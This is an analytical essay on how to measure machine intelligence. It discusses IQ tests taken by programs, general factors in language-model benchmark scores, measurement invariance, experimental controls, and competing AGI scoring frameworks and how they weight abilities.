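The program took advantage of most IQ questions coming in a few formats. It was good at filling in a missing number or letter in a series and at finding a prefix or suffix that completes several words. For number series, it tried a set of rules. In 7, 10, 13, 16, each number is 3 more than the last. In 3, 5, 9, 17, 33, each is double the last, minus 1. The program also had a rule for 0, 1, 3, 6, 11, 19, where each number is the sum of the previous two, plus 2 (so the next is 32). For formats it couldn't handle, such as finding the odd one out, Sanghi and Dowe gave it the average score for random guessing. On some tests, it still scored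 an IQ above 100, the human average.

The program could do this on tests it hadn't seen before, so it wasn't just reciting stored answers. But a person with the same score could probably also follow a recipe or explain a joke. Expectations like these are much of the reason for giving people IQ tests, and none of them hold for the program. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded in 2012 that conventional IQ tests are not for machines, since psychologists have refined them for over a century to work well for humans.

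The experiment shows that a score above 100 doesn't necessarily mean the same thing in a machine as in a person, but not that every human test is so easy to beat. The program could not have told an examiner why car tyres contain rubber. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo agreed that Detterman's specialists could assemble a battery that the average person would pass and the program would fail, but they worried about choosing tests for that reason.

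A test battery chosen that way would be a sophisticated CAPTCHA. CAPTCHAs are puzzles that most people find easy and current software can't solve, such as reading distorted letters on a website. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo expected the battery to need changing year after year as AI improved.

Such a battery could also be a poor measure of intelligence. Completing a series has a high loading on g in people, yet a student's program could do it. Reading distorted letters kept software out of websites for years, though it presumably has a very low loading because people do it without thinking. Testers who keep whatever machines fail may therefore discard series completion and keep letter reading.

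This is an objection to choosing tests because machines fail them, but a tester can still have another good reason to include such a test. For example, the WAIS Comprehension questions draw on everyday knowledge, which would be a reason to include them even if every machine passed.

### Why the statistics need a population

Psychologists usually define the difficulty of a question by the share of people who get it wrong. They calculate a test's loading on g from correlations in a sample of people. Both figures therefore depend on the group of people tested as well as on the question or test.

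This is rarely a problem for people, because there is a natural population to sample from, but there is no such population of machines. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo noted that a machine could show any behaviour a computer can produce, and that someone could write a program that answers the difficult questions and fails the easy ones.

A small example shows what this does to a correlation. Suppose three people score (3, 4), (6, 5) and (9, 9) on two tests. The average is 6 on both tests, so the differences from the average are (−3, −2), (0, −1) and (3, 3). Multiplying each pair and adding the results gives 6 + 0 + 9 = 15. The squared differences add up to 18 on the first test and 14 on the second, so the correlation is 15/√(18 × 14), or about 0.94.

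Now suppose three programs take the same tests and score (10, 2), (6, 6) and (2, 10). The averages are again 6, but the correlation is −1. A single ability that helps with both tests could explain the people's scores but not the programs', because the higher a program scores on one test, the lower it scores on the other.

The correlation for the programs also depends on which programs the tester includes. If we add a very weak program that scores (0, 0) and a very strong one that scores (12, 12), the correlation rises from −1 to about 0.38. Adding people to a sample can change a correlation too, but a psychologist who wants to describe, say, Spanish adults knows who belongs in the sample. It's much less clear whether a sample of programs should include a weak program from last year.

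The scope problem is less serious for people because g makes the choice of tests less important. Spearman held that any test is suitable for measuring intelligence as long as it correlates with g, a principle he called the indifference of the indicator. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites a finding that g factors from independently constructed batteries correlate above 0.95, which is good evidence for something like Spearman's principle. Two psychologists who disagree about which tests to include could therefore still rank people in nearly the same order.

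Dowe and Hernández-Orallo thought it unclear whether machines have a g factor, so a test for machines can't rely on one. They proposed deriving a question's difficulty mathematically from the question itself, which is part of the idea behind universal tests.

### Language models as test-takers

Large language models, which learn to predict the next word from huge amounts of text, gave researchers something closer to a population. Websites now list thousands of these models with scores on the same benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), so researchers can treat each model as a test-taker and run a factor analysis.

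In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) began with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They used 12 tests, which they sorted by content into four of the broad abilities in CHC theory: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45–0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40–50% in people.

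Ilić and Gignac did not find the four broad abilities. Fitting the structure they had planned produced negative variances, which are impossible. They ended up with the general factor and one other factor that combined reading with specialised knowledge.

The choice of tests may have strengthened the general factor. All 12 used text, and none measured spatial ability. The three tests of specialised knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or more, so they were almost one test given three times.

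Later studies have mostly found a dominant factor too. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) reported a general factor that didn't explain some of the links between tests. For example, with that factor removed, scores on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, correlated negatively with scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor behind ten widely used benchmarks.

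*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) has the largest sample, with 4,395 models and 19 tasks ranging from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. Krakauer had complete scores for only 19 models but also looked at how the results changed over time.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variance accounted for by the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
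| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the variance that five factors explained together |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because Krakauer used principal component analysis, a related method that doesn't separate what the tests share from the noise in each one. The number of factors isn't settled either. Kearns describes an early study in which Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models and found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

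### General ability, or shared data and scale

Something like g appears in samples of language models. One explanation is that some models have more of a general ability than others. But the models also differ in size and age, and they learned from much of the same text. Any of these could make scores on different tests rise and fall together.

Size is the easiest explanation to check, because developers often publish how many parameters (adjustable values) a model has. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the number of parameters correlated with the general factor at 0.54. Kearns found an average correlation between tasks of 0.64, which dropped to 0.48 after subtracting what size alone would predict. Size seems to explain part of the correlation, but a good deal of it remains.

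Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for a language model's size. The evidence is a new statistical model in which the 72% factor disappears and three smaller ones explain 41%, 36% and 14%. Unlike the original, this model includes each language model's size and also rescales the scores to allow for an S-shaped relationship between ability and performance. When Kearns rescaled the scores without including size, the three largest factors explained almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%), so the rescaling seems to have split the factor. This is a problem for counting abilities, because the count depended on how the researcher expressed the scores.

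If a sample contains old models that are bad at everything and new ones that are good at everything, all the tests will correlate, as happened with the very weak and very strong programs in the toy example. Krakauer found that release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores on each of five benchmarks. Removing this trend lowered the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%, which is still high.

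Krakauer also used four benchmarks to compare models from the same period. The first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer suggests that general ability began to split into separate abilities when developers introduced models that specialise in long chains of reasoning. That could be right, but four models are far too few to establish it, and Krakauer calls results from such small samples provisional.

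Shared training data is harder to rule out. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so a model that learns more of this text might improve at law, medicine and history at once. The adjustments for size and date would not remove this effect.

Even in people, a common factor in test scores doesn't show that there is a common mechanism. Serpico and Frixione (2018), in *Can the g Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?*, argue that the g of psychometrics is a property of a population and doesn't correspond to a particular mechanism in anyone's brain. They describe a "mutualist" theory in which separate mental processes help one another to develop. A child with a good memory might learn more words and then use those words to reason better. The child's scores would rise together without any general ability causing them to.

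The scores may also reflect achievement rather than intelligence, which *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) defines as the maximal capacity to achieve a *novel* goal. Achievement is what someone has gained in a particular field through instruction or practice. A law graduate who passes the bar exam after months of study has shown achievement, and so has a language model that learned from the material in the test.

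The same test can measure a general ability or a practised skill, depending on who takes it. A typical adult can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. Gignac and Szodorai describe two students who practised for about 250 hours and reached 68 and 82 digits. These scores don't show that the students' general memory had become ten times better. In another experiment, practice with digits didn't help people remember letters.

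Gignac and Szodorai judged in 2024 that there was stronger evidence for achievement in AI systems than for intelligence. Their judgment applied to the systems of the time and could change as models solve problems that nobody had solved when their training ended. But the distinction still matters for factor studies, because if all the tests cover material in the models' training data, a general factor might reflect only that some models were trained on more of everything.

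Gignac and Szodorai define artificial general intelligence as the variance that AI systems' scores share across diverse tasks. "General" in this sense also doesn't mean "high", because such a factor could appear in a sample of systems that are all fairly incompetent, just as researchers have found general factors in dogs and deer.

### Whether people and models can share a scale

A tester can compare a model's score with a person's only if the test has measurement invariance, which means that it measures the same construct in the same way in both groups. For example, suppose that people's expected score on a vocabulary test is 20 + 10 × verbal ability, but language models' expected score is 50 + 10 × verbal ability because models have read so much more. If a person and a model both score 60, the person's verbal ability is 4 and the model's is 1.

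Psychologists usually test for invariance in steps. They check whether the same tests group together in both samples, then whether the loadings are equal (the 10s in the example), and then whether the starting points are equal (the 20 and the 50). At each step, they make the model use the same values for both groups and see whether it fits noticeably worse. If the starting points differ, as in the example, equal scores don't mean equal ability.

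The evidence from language models covers only parts of this. Ilić and Gignac's result is discouraging for the first step, since the tests didn't group as CHC theory suggests. But they assigned the tests to abilities by judgement and didn't give them to people, so the assignment could be wrong.

Krakauer checked whether the loadings changed as newer models joined the sample. With four benchmarks, they stayed between 0.48 and 0.52. With a fifth benchmark of difficult science questions, adding one model, DeepSeek V3, changed the direction of the main component by 6.4 degrees. This isn't a formal test of invariance. Each new sample contained all the earlier models, which makes large changes unlikely, and four tests that all correlate strongly will have nearly equal loadings anyway. The analysis also compares models only with other models.

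Comparing models with people requires tests that people can finish, but HellaSwag has 10,042 questions. *Psychometrically derived 60-question benchmarks* presents short versions of HellaSwag and two other benchmarks, each with about 60 questions, developed from the scores of 591 language models. People would still have to take the short versions before anyone could check whether the questions work the same way for people and models.

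### Using human tests with controls

Human tests can still provide good evidence about machines if the tester investigates how the machine gets its answers. Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a keynote at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, borrows methods for this from research on babies and animals. Mitchell proposes six principles:

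1. Be aware of the human tendency to see human qualities in other things.
2. Be sceptical of every explanation, including your own, and run control experiments for the alternatives.
3. Vary the questions to see whether the ability holds up.
4. Be curious about the mechanism behind the performance.
5. Distinguish a lack of ability from trouble with the format of the test.
6. Analyse errors, and take negative results seriously.

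The classic control experiment involved Clever Hans, a German horse that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. An official investigation in 1904 judged the horse's abilities to be genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, or when the horse couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been stopping at the right number by reading tiny changes in people's expressions. The arithmetic questions would have been a good test for a child, but they couldn't show anything about a horse without this extra check.

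Varying the questions can be just as revealing. In a common analogy puzzle, test-takers are told that *abc* changes to *abd* and must say what *pqrs* should change to. OpenAI's GPT-3 had matched or beaten people on puzzles like this. Mitchell and Martha Lewis then changed the order of the alphabet and told the test-takers the new order. People did about as well as before, while GPT-3 and the later GPT models they tested did much worse. A similar check, such as hiding a number series in a short story, would probably have exposed the Perl program.

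Mitchell's group also examined the reasons behind correct answers on ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the test-taker works out a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. When people produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for three AI models, including OpenAI's o3. The models received the colours as numbers, and one based its rule on the numbers themselves, which people looking at coloured squares couldn't have done. So a person and a model could earn the same point on the same question for different reasons, which measurement invariance is supposed to exclude.

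Accuracy can also make a model look worse than it is. When the same models received the puzzles as images, they did badly overall, but they sometimes stated the right rule and then failed to apply it because they misjudged the size of the grid. Their accuracy therefore depended partly on how well they read the images, as well as on their abstract reasoning. Newer models may well do better on both versions, but the checks would be equally useful for them.

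A control can only rule out an explanation that somebody has thought of. In 2007 researchers reported that infants preferred a puppet that helped another puppet up a hill to one that pushed it down. They had run several controls, but in 2012 another group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scene. In that group's experiments, the infants' choices depended on the bouncing. The original lead author disputed this. In 2024, 17 years after the first report, a much larger study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

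Good controls also don't determine which abilities to test. A tester could be certain that a machine reasons well by analogy and still not know whether the test battery should include musical ability.

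## Lists of human abilities used to choose the tests

Psychologists have spent a century sorting human abilities, so an obvious way to choose tests for a machine is to test everything on their list. Several proposals for measuring artificial general intelligence (AGI) do this. They draw on much of the same research, but they differ on whether to include speed, social skill or control of a body, and on how much each ability should count.

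### Checking a test against a list

The idea of a "cognitive decathlon" dates from the early 1990s. AI systems would compete for a total score across many events, so a good all-rounder could win without beating the specialists at anything. DARPA, the US military's research agency, became interested in the 2000s, when it wanted a challenge for AI to rival its successful one for vehicles. It commissioned a report from the research organisation MITRE on why earlier proposals had failed. Simpson and Twardy, in *Refining the Cognitive Decathlon*, list the report's criteria for a good challenge:

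- a clear and compelling demonstration of cognition
- clear and simple measurement
- results that break down into parts and help to diagnose weaknesses
- goals that are ambitious but not unrealistic
- appeal to the general public
- motivation for researchers

To be a compelling demonstration, the test had to represent a range of problems, require several abilities at once, and be impossible to pass with tricks or brute-force computing. These criteria rule out many bad tests, but they don't specify which abilities a good one should cover.

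Mueller and colleagues then designed a "decathlon" of 23 tasks for BICA, a DARPA programme to build agents that could learn and be taught like humans. The tasks included recognising a rotated object, searching a space and copying someone's movements. Simpson and Twardy noted which CHC abilities each task seemed to measure. They recommended adding tests of fluid reasoning, reading and writing, quantitative knowledge, processing speed and reaction time. They also wanted tests of at least two narrow abilities for every broad one, to avoid construct underrepresentation.

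The comparison also showed gaps in the list. The ten-ability version of CHC that Simpson and Twardy used had no place for the decathlon's tests of simple eye and hand movements, and it didn't directly cover attention or the understanding of causes. Using a human list as a checklist is fairly safe, since the designer only has to ask whether each omission was deliberate.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has published a list of abilities intended for both people and machines. Hernández-Orallo's *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities* presents fourteen abilities that he and Vold compiled from human psychology, animal research and the main areas of AI. They include memory, visual processing, planning, navigation, self-control, understanding other minds and judging one's own reliability.

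Hernández-Orallo did not simply copy CHC because CHC reflects correlations in one species. It can group two quite different abilities because they happen to go together in people, and it can separate similar abilities because different genes or parts of the brain handle them. The fourteen-ability list therefore keeps two abilities separate if a system could conceivably master one while failing at the other.

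This rule doesn't require a population of machines, but it can't explain why the list stops at fourteen. A program may be able to add but not divide, yet division doesn't need its own heading. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges the tension between keeping abilities distinct, covering everything and keeping the list manageable. For instance, the list includes only vision and hearing, as the most representative senses, and leaves out smell.

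### Ten abilities at 10% each

The best-known recent list comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, the paper adapts ten broad abilities from CHC theory and gives each 10% of the total score. Kevin McGrew, whose work on CHC is among the paper's main sources, is a co-author.

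Hendrycks and colleagues scored two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. The table shows how many of the ten available points each model received.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Calculate a probability with several dice | 4 | 10 |
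| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address that someone mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
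| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's 57% is the share of available points it earned, not the share of people it outperformed. The standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every dimension they test, and that a college degree isn't enough, so most graduates would presumably score lower.

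The definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so a grader can use the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, and the definition can remain usable after models saturate any one benchmark. But two graders may give the same model different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable.

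Each ability nominally counts for 10%, but a single weakness, such as GPT-5's poor vision, can lower the scores for several abilities. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) discusses a visual reasoning test on which top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as text descriptions, and concludes that the remaining problem is probably perception, not reasoning. If so, GPT-5 lost points for reasoning as well as for visual processing because of its poor vision. It also lost three of the four points for visual working memory. Vision therefore counts for more than 10% in practice, because many of the tasks for other abilities involve pictures.

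Both sets of scores are now badly dated. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the definition's website, and nobody seems to have published a full set of scores for a 2026 model. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected GPT-5.4 to beat GPT-5, especially on memory, if it ran inside software that let it act as an agent, but gave no number. Later models have done much better on some related tests. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test that uses unfamiliar games, where earlier leading models had scored about 1%. So the 57% helps explain how the scoring works but is little use for judging what AI can do today.

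### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, present a framework from Google DeepMind that also has ten headings, though not the same ten. Eight are basic faculties:

- **Perception:** taking in information from the environment
- **Generation:** producing text, speech, movements and computer commands
- **Attention:** focusing on what matters
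- **Learning:** acquiring knowledge and skills
- **Memory:** storing and retrieving information over time
- **Reasoning:** drawing valid conclusions
- **Metacognition:** knowing about, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking
- **Executive functions:** planning, resisting habitual responses and switching between tasks

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that require several of the basic faculties to work together.

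CHC theory comes mainly from differences between people's test scores. Burnell and colleagues also draw on laboratory experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models. The choice of sources affects which abilities are listed, because factor analysis can easily miss an ability that every healthy adult has. A study of patients who have lost that ability can show how much people depend on it.

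The proposed evaluation has three steps:

1. Give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be unpublished, in varied formats, and of varied difficulty for people, and a third party should check them.
2. Give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, with the same instructions and the same tools.
3. For each faculty, calculate the percentage of people that the system outperforms.

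The result is an ability profile, which gives a separate estimate for each faculty and no total score. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it with three hypothetical systems and don't score any real ones. They are working with academics to develop the tests, because existing benchmarks have large gaps in several faculties.

Percentiles are easier to interpret than points, but they can mislead when read together. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the human median on all ten faculties can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but the half it matches differs from one faculty to the next. If the faculties were unrelated, a system exactly at the median on all of them would beat only one person in 1,024 on all ten (½¹⁰). Human abilities are correlated, so the real share would be larger, but still well below half.

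### Where the two lists disagree

Both frameworks aim to cover human cognition and both have ten headings, yet they treat several abilities quite differently.

| Ability | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | One of the ten | Not a faculty, but something to measure on every task |
| Social cognition | Spread across other abilities | One of the ten |
| Motor control | Left out, except for moving a mouse pointer | Part of generation |
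| Metacognition | No heading, though avoiding false "memories" earns 4 points | One of the ten |
| Creativity | No heading, though producing many ideas earns points under retrieval | Not a faculty, but related processes are covered |
| Text perception | Part of reading and writing | A separate form of perception, alongside vision and hearing |
| Tool use | Mostly a way of hiding weaknesses | Part of generation |

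Processing speed makes up 10% of the AGI score because it is one of the broad abilities in CHC. Burnell and colleagues agree that it is partly cognitive, since a good strategy saves time, but point out that it also depends on hardware and network connections. Their case is strong, because a company could raise its model's speed score by buying faster chips, and few people would say that this had made the model more intelligent. Hernández-Orallo also leaves speed out, arguing that it isn't really an ability.

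**Social cognition.** In the AGI score, understanding what other people believe and want is worth 2 points under reasoning. Empathy falls under common sense, and recognising emotions in faces under image captioning. A system with very poor social skills could therefore lose only a few points. Burnell and colleagues give social cognition its own heading because applying several faculties together in a social setting is a challenge in itself. Their list of social skills includes cooperation, negotiation, persuasion and deception, and they note that the last two could be harmful.

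Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch because they want to measure what a mind can do, not the quality of its limbs or sensors. Burnell and colleagues include control of a body or a robot, but they separate carrying out an action from deciding which action to take. They don't cover touch, smell or temperature in detail because it is unclear how much these senses matter for intelligent behaviour, though they think such senses could be very useful to a robot that cooks.

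**Metacognition.** A system that knows when it is likely to be wrong can ask for help. Burnell and colleagues test directly for this ability, as well as for noticing errors and knowing one's own limits. The closest item in the AGI score is the 4 points for not making up facts, where GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got zero. Hendrycks and colleagues explain why they leave out physical skills but don't discuss leaving out the rest of metacognition.

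**Creativity.** People often define a creative product as both new and good. Burnell and colleagues object that judgements of quality are subjective, and that producing new and good things may just be part of being intelligent. They instead test some of the abilities and knowledge that creativity draws on, such as flexible thinking and general knowledge. The AGI score gives points for thinking of many uses for a pencil, which is similar to the tin-can task in the creativity tests that Bringsjord and Schimanski wanted to include.

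**Text perception.** People take in text only through their senses, usually sight. A language model receives it directly, as a series of numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. Burnell and colleagues include this ability even though humans don't have it, because today's systems depend on it for so much of what they do. They ask that an AGI understand a text at least as well as a person reading it on a page.

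**Tool use.** When an assistant answers a history question by searching the web, Hendrycks and colleagues would call this a "capability contortion", in which a system uses one strength to make up for a weakness elsewhere. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, partly because outsiders often can't separate the tools from the model. But they recognise that a test of historical memory then becomes a test of searching, and that a model seems to grow more intelligent when someone improves the software around it. They say the people in the comparison should at least have the same tools. Hernández-Orallo goes further and argues that people in general should take tests with the tools they normally use, as many mathematics exams already allow.

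The dispute over tools comes from a deeper disagreement about what to measure. Burnell and colleagues care about what a system can accomplish and deliberately ignore how it does it, so they don't separate short-term from long-term memory, which they describe as mechanisms of the human brain that may not be relevant to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether a system has the same underlying abilities as people, so they have separate headings for working memory, storage and retrieval. An assistant that writes itself notes and reads them the next day might do well on the first approach and badly on the second. Neither approach is wrong, but a tester has to choose one before deciding which abilities to list.

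### Half the score for senses and movement

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) also starts from CHC theory but gives much more weight to the body. LAPITHS is a framework for judging whether an AI system is a plausible model of human thinking. Centaur is a language model that other researchers trained on millions of decisions from psychology experiments and proposed as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. Da Pelo and colleagues argue that predicting people's behaviour doesn't show that a system thinks as people do.

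One part of LAPITHS is a score for generality, which covers five domains. Four are cognitive: quantitative knowledge, fluid reasoning, visual processing, and language and verbal knowledge. The fifth combines senses such as touch and smell with movement. A system gets 1 for covering a domain, 0.5 for covering it partly and 0 for not covering it. The formula is

generality = 0.5 × (average of the four cognitive scores) + 0.5 × (sensory and motor score).

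Each cognitive domain therefore counts for 12.5% and the sensory and motor domain for 50%. A language model that covered all four cognitive domains but had no body would score 0.5, the same as a robot that moved and sensed its surroundings well but couldn't count, reason, interpret an image or understand language.

Da Pelo and colleagues justify the weighting by the importance of the body in human cognition, which is a reason to include the body but doesn't explain why it should count for exactly half. They leave memory and speed out of generality and assess them separately by comparing the system's performance with people's. A system loses marks for being faster than people as well as for being slower. If it answers in a tenth of the time a person needs, its timing score is 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 0.53, while a system that takes exactly as long as a person scores 1.

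Matching human speed makes sense as a requirement for a model of the human mind, since a model of how people multiply should take about as long as they do, but it would be an absurd measure of a machine's capability. The three frameworks therefore treat speed differently. It earns points in the AGI score, counts as a separate performance measure for Burnell and colleagues, and has to match human speed in LAPITHS.

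### One set of results, several totals

GPT-5's published scores show how much these choices can matter. In the order of the earlier table, they are 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3. A tester who thinks that speed isn't an ability would drop the speed score of 3, leaving 54 points out of 90, or 60%. Someone who wants to measure thinking apart from the senses might also drop vision and hearing, leaving 44 out of 70, or about 63%.

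The total score also depends on how finely the list divides each ability. Three of the ten headings concern memory, and GPT-5 did badly on all of them. The OECD list has a single heading for memory processes. Averaging GPT-5's three memory scores and counting them as one ability out of eight would raise its total to about 65%. Merging general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics instead would lower the total to about 47%, because GPT-5 was nearly perfect on those three.

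| How the tester combines the scores | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten abilities equally | 27% | 57% |
| Without speed | 27% | 60% |
| Without vision, hearing and speed | 34% | 63% |
| Three memory abilities merged into one | 29% | 65% |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics merged into one | 19% | 47% |
| Geometric mean of all ten | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. When each of two models is better on at least one ability, the weights can determine which one scores higher overall. The weights also affect how far each model seems to be from 100%, which is the figure people quote in arguments about when AGI will arrive. Khoja, for example, gave even odds that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and later reported being more confident in that forecast.

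CHC theory doesn't specify how to weight abilities when scoring a machine. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted them equally to reward breadth, and they acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. They recommend reporting the full profile of scores, because a system that can't store long-term memories could score 90% overall and still be badly impaired by a kind of amnesia.

### Stopping strengths from hiding weaknesses

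The last row of the table uses the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) argues for some penalty of this kind, on the grounds that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area. An ordinary average, by contrast, lets excellent mathematics make up for a lack of memory.

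A system that scores 90 on one ability and 10 on another has an ordinary average of 50. Its geometric mean is √(90 × 10), or 30, and its harmonic mean, which is stricter, is 2/(1/90 + 1/10), or 18. A system that scores 50 on both abilities gets 50 on all three measures, so the geometric and harmonic means penalize uneven scores.

All three are cases of one formula. Raise every score to the power *p*, average the results, and raise that average to the power 1/*p*. When *p* is 1, this gives the ordinary average, and when *p* is −1, it gives the harmonic mean. The geometric mean is the value it approaches as *p* gets close to 0. Fourati calculates the result for the whole range of *p* from −1 to 1 and then averages over the range. By this measure, GPT-4 scored 7% and GPT-5 scored 24%. (Fourati used an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5.)

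Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number because they cause problems in these formulas. Without this replacement, GPT-5's geometric mean would be 0% instead of the 16% the paper reports. The 16% has no real meaning, because it depends on the number chosen. Making that number a thousand times smaller would roughly halve the result, since the tenth root of 1,000 is about 2.

The geometric mean is also extremely sensitive to scores near zero. If GPT-5 had scored 1% on long-term memory storage, its geometric mean would have jumped from 0% to about 39%. Averaging over many values of *p* makes such jumps smaller but doesn't remove the effect of a zero. For negative *p*, a single zero makes the result close to zero, so almost half of the range adds almost nothing to the average. Even a system with nine perfect scores and one zero would get less than 45%.

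Fourati offers some outside evidence for the measure. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult set of visual puzzles. Those scores are closer to the 24% that the measure gives GPT-5 than to its ordinary average of 58%. But the percentage of puzzles a model solves depends on how difficult the designers made them, so with easier puzzles the ordinary average might have looked like the better match.

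A more serious problem appears when Fourati applies the strict averages within each ability. GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning falls from 70% to 19% because it got zero on the card-sorting task, which accounts for only a tenth of that ability. Fourati takes results like this as a sign that even 24% is too generous. But they also show that the score depends on how finely somebody divides the list, since a zero is more likely when there are more parts.

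Strict averages therefore make the scope problem harder. With an ordinary average, wrongly including speed as one of ten abilities can lower a system's score by at most 10 points. With a geometric mean, a zero on any ability makes the overall score zero, so adding smell would give zero to every system without a chemical sensor, however well it did on everything else. Fourati applies the same method to 17 assorted benchmarks, which shows that it works with any list, and says that the result is only as good as the benchmarks' coverage. A designer needs a much better reason to include an ability in a geometric mean than in an ordinary average.

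### What a human list can justify

The best argument for using lists of human abilities is that people are the only known example of general intelligence. Billions of people hold down jobs, raise children and learn new languages, which shows that roughly these abilities are sufficient for such things. A designer who invents a list from scratch has no comparable evidence that the abilities on it are enough.

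Lists of human abilities also make results easy to interpret. From a zero for long-term memory storage, an engineer can see what is missing and a user can see what to expect. Because psychologists drew up the categories for other purposes, it is harder for a company to choose the ones that make its product look good, or for a sceptic to keep only the tasks that machines fail, though both can still argue about the weights.

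Comparability with people is a weaker advantage than it seems, because a test with a familiar label may not measure the same thing in a machine. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out that the correlations Ilić and Gignac found among language models don't establish that the CHC categories apply to those models, or that any pattern will carry over to later ones. The paper also cites a study in which language models' ranking on psychological tests designed for people didn't match their behaviour on related tasks. For sexism and racism, the two went in opposite directions.

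The main argument against using lists of human abilities is that they include human traits that have little to do with intelligence. In the Stroop test, for example, people see the word "red" printed in blue and must name the ink colour. They find this hard because reading is automatic for them. Simpson and Twardy didn't expect machines in general to share the difficulty, though a simple neural network did show it after more training on reading words than on naming colours. The test is therefore useful for finding out whether a system learns as people do, but a machine that does it easily isn't any less intelligent.

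Lists of human abilities also leave out what people can't do. Burnell and colleagues mention LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, and the direct generation of images. They expect AI systems to develop further abilities that don't fit their ten faculties. Hendrycks and colleagues go slightly beyond the human standard by including 3 points in their score for generating images and short videos, such as a realistic clip of somebody typing, which most well-educated adults couldn't produce without a camera.

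How damaging these objections are depends on what a tester wants to claim. If the claim is that a machine can do whatever an educated person can do, the list should by definition include human abilities and leave out LiDAR. A low score then correctly shows that the machine can't yet match people. Todd doubts that even a perfect score would be enough, because some human abilities are hard to turn into a benchmark, but this is a reason to extend the list rather than abandon it.

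If the claim is about the machine's intelligence, the same list is much harder to defend. A deaf professor would lose most of the 10 points for auditory processing and the 2 points for auditory working memory, but nobody would conclude that the professor was about a tenth less intelligent than a hearing colleague. A psychologist would choose tests that don't depend on hearing, because the aim is to measure the professor's thinking. It's less clear which tests to leave out for a machine that has never had ears, a body or a human kind of memory, and we can't decide that from a list of human abilities.

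## Tests meant to cover every possible problem

Any list of abilities depends on what its author thinks to include, so some researchers have tried to avoid choosing abilities. Their tests draw on every problem a computer could set, and a formula determines how much each problem counts.

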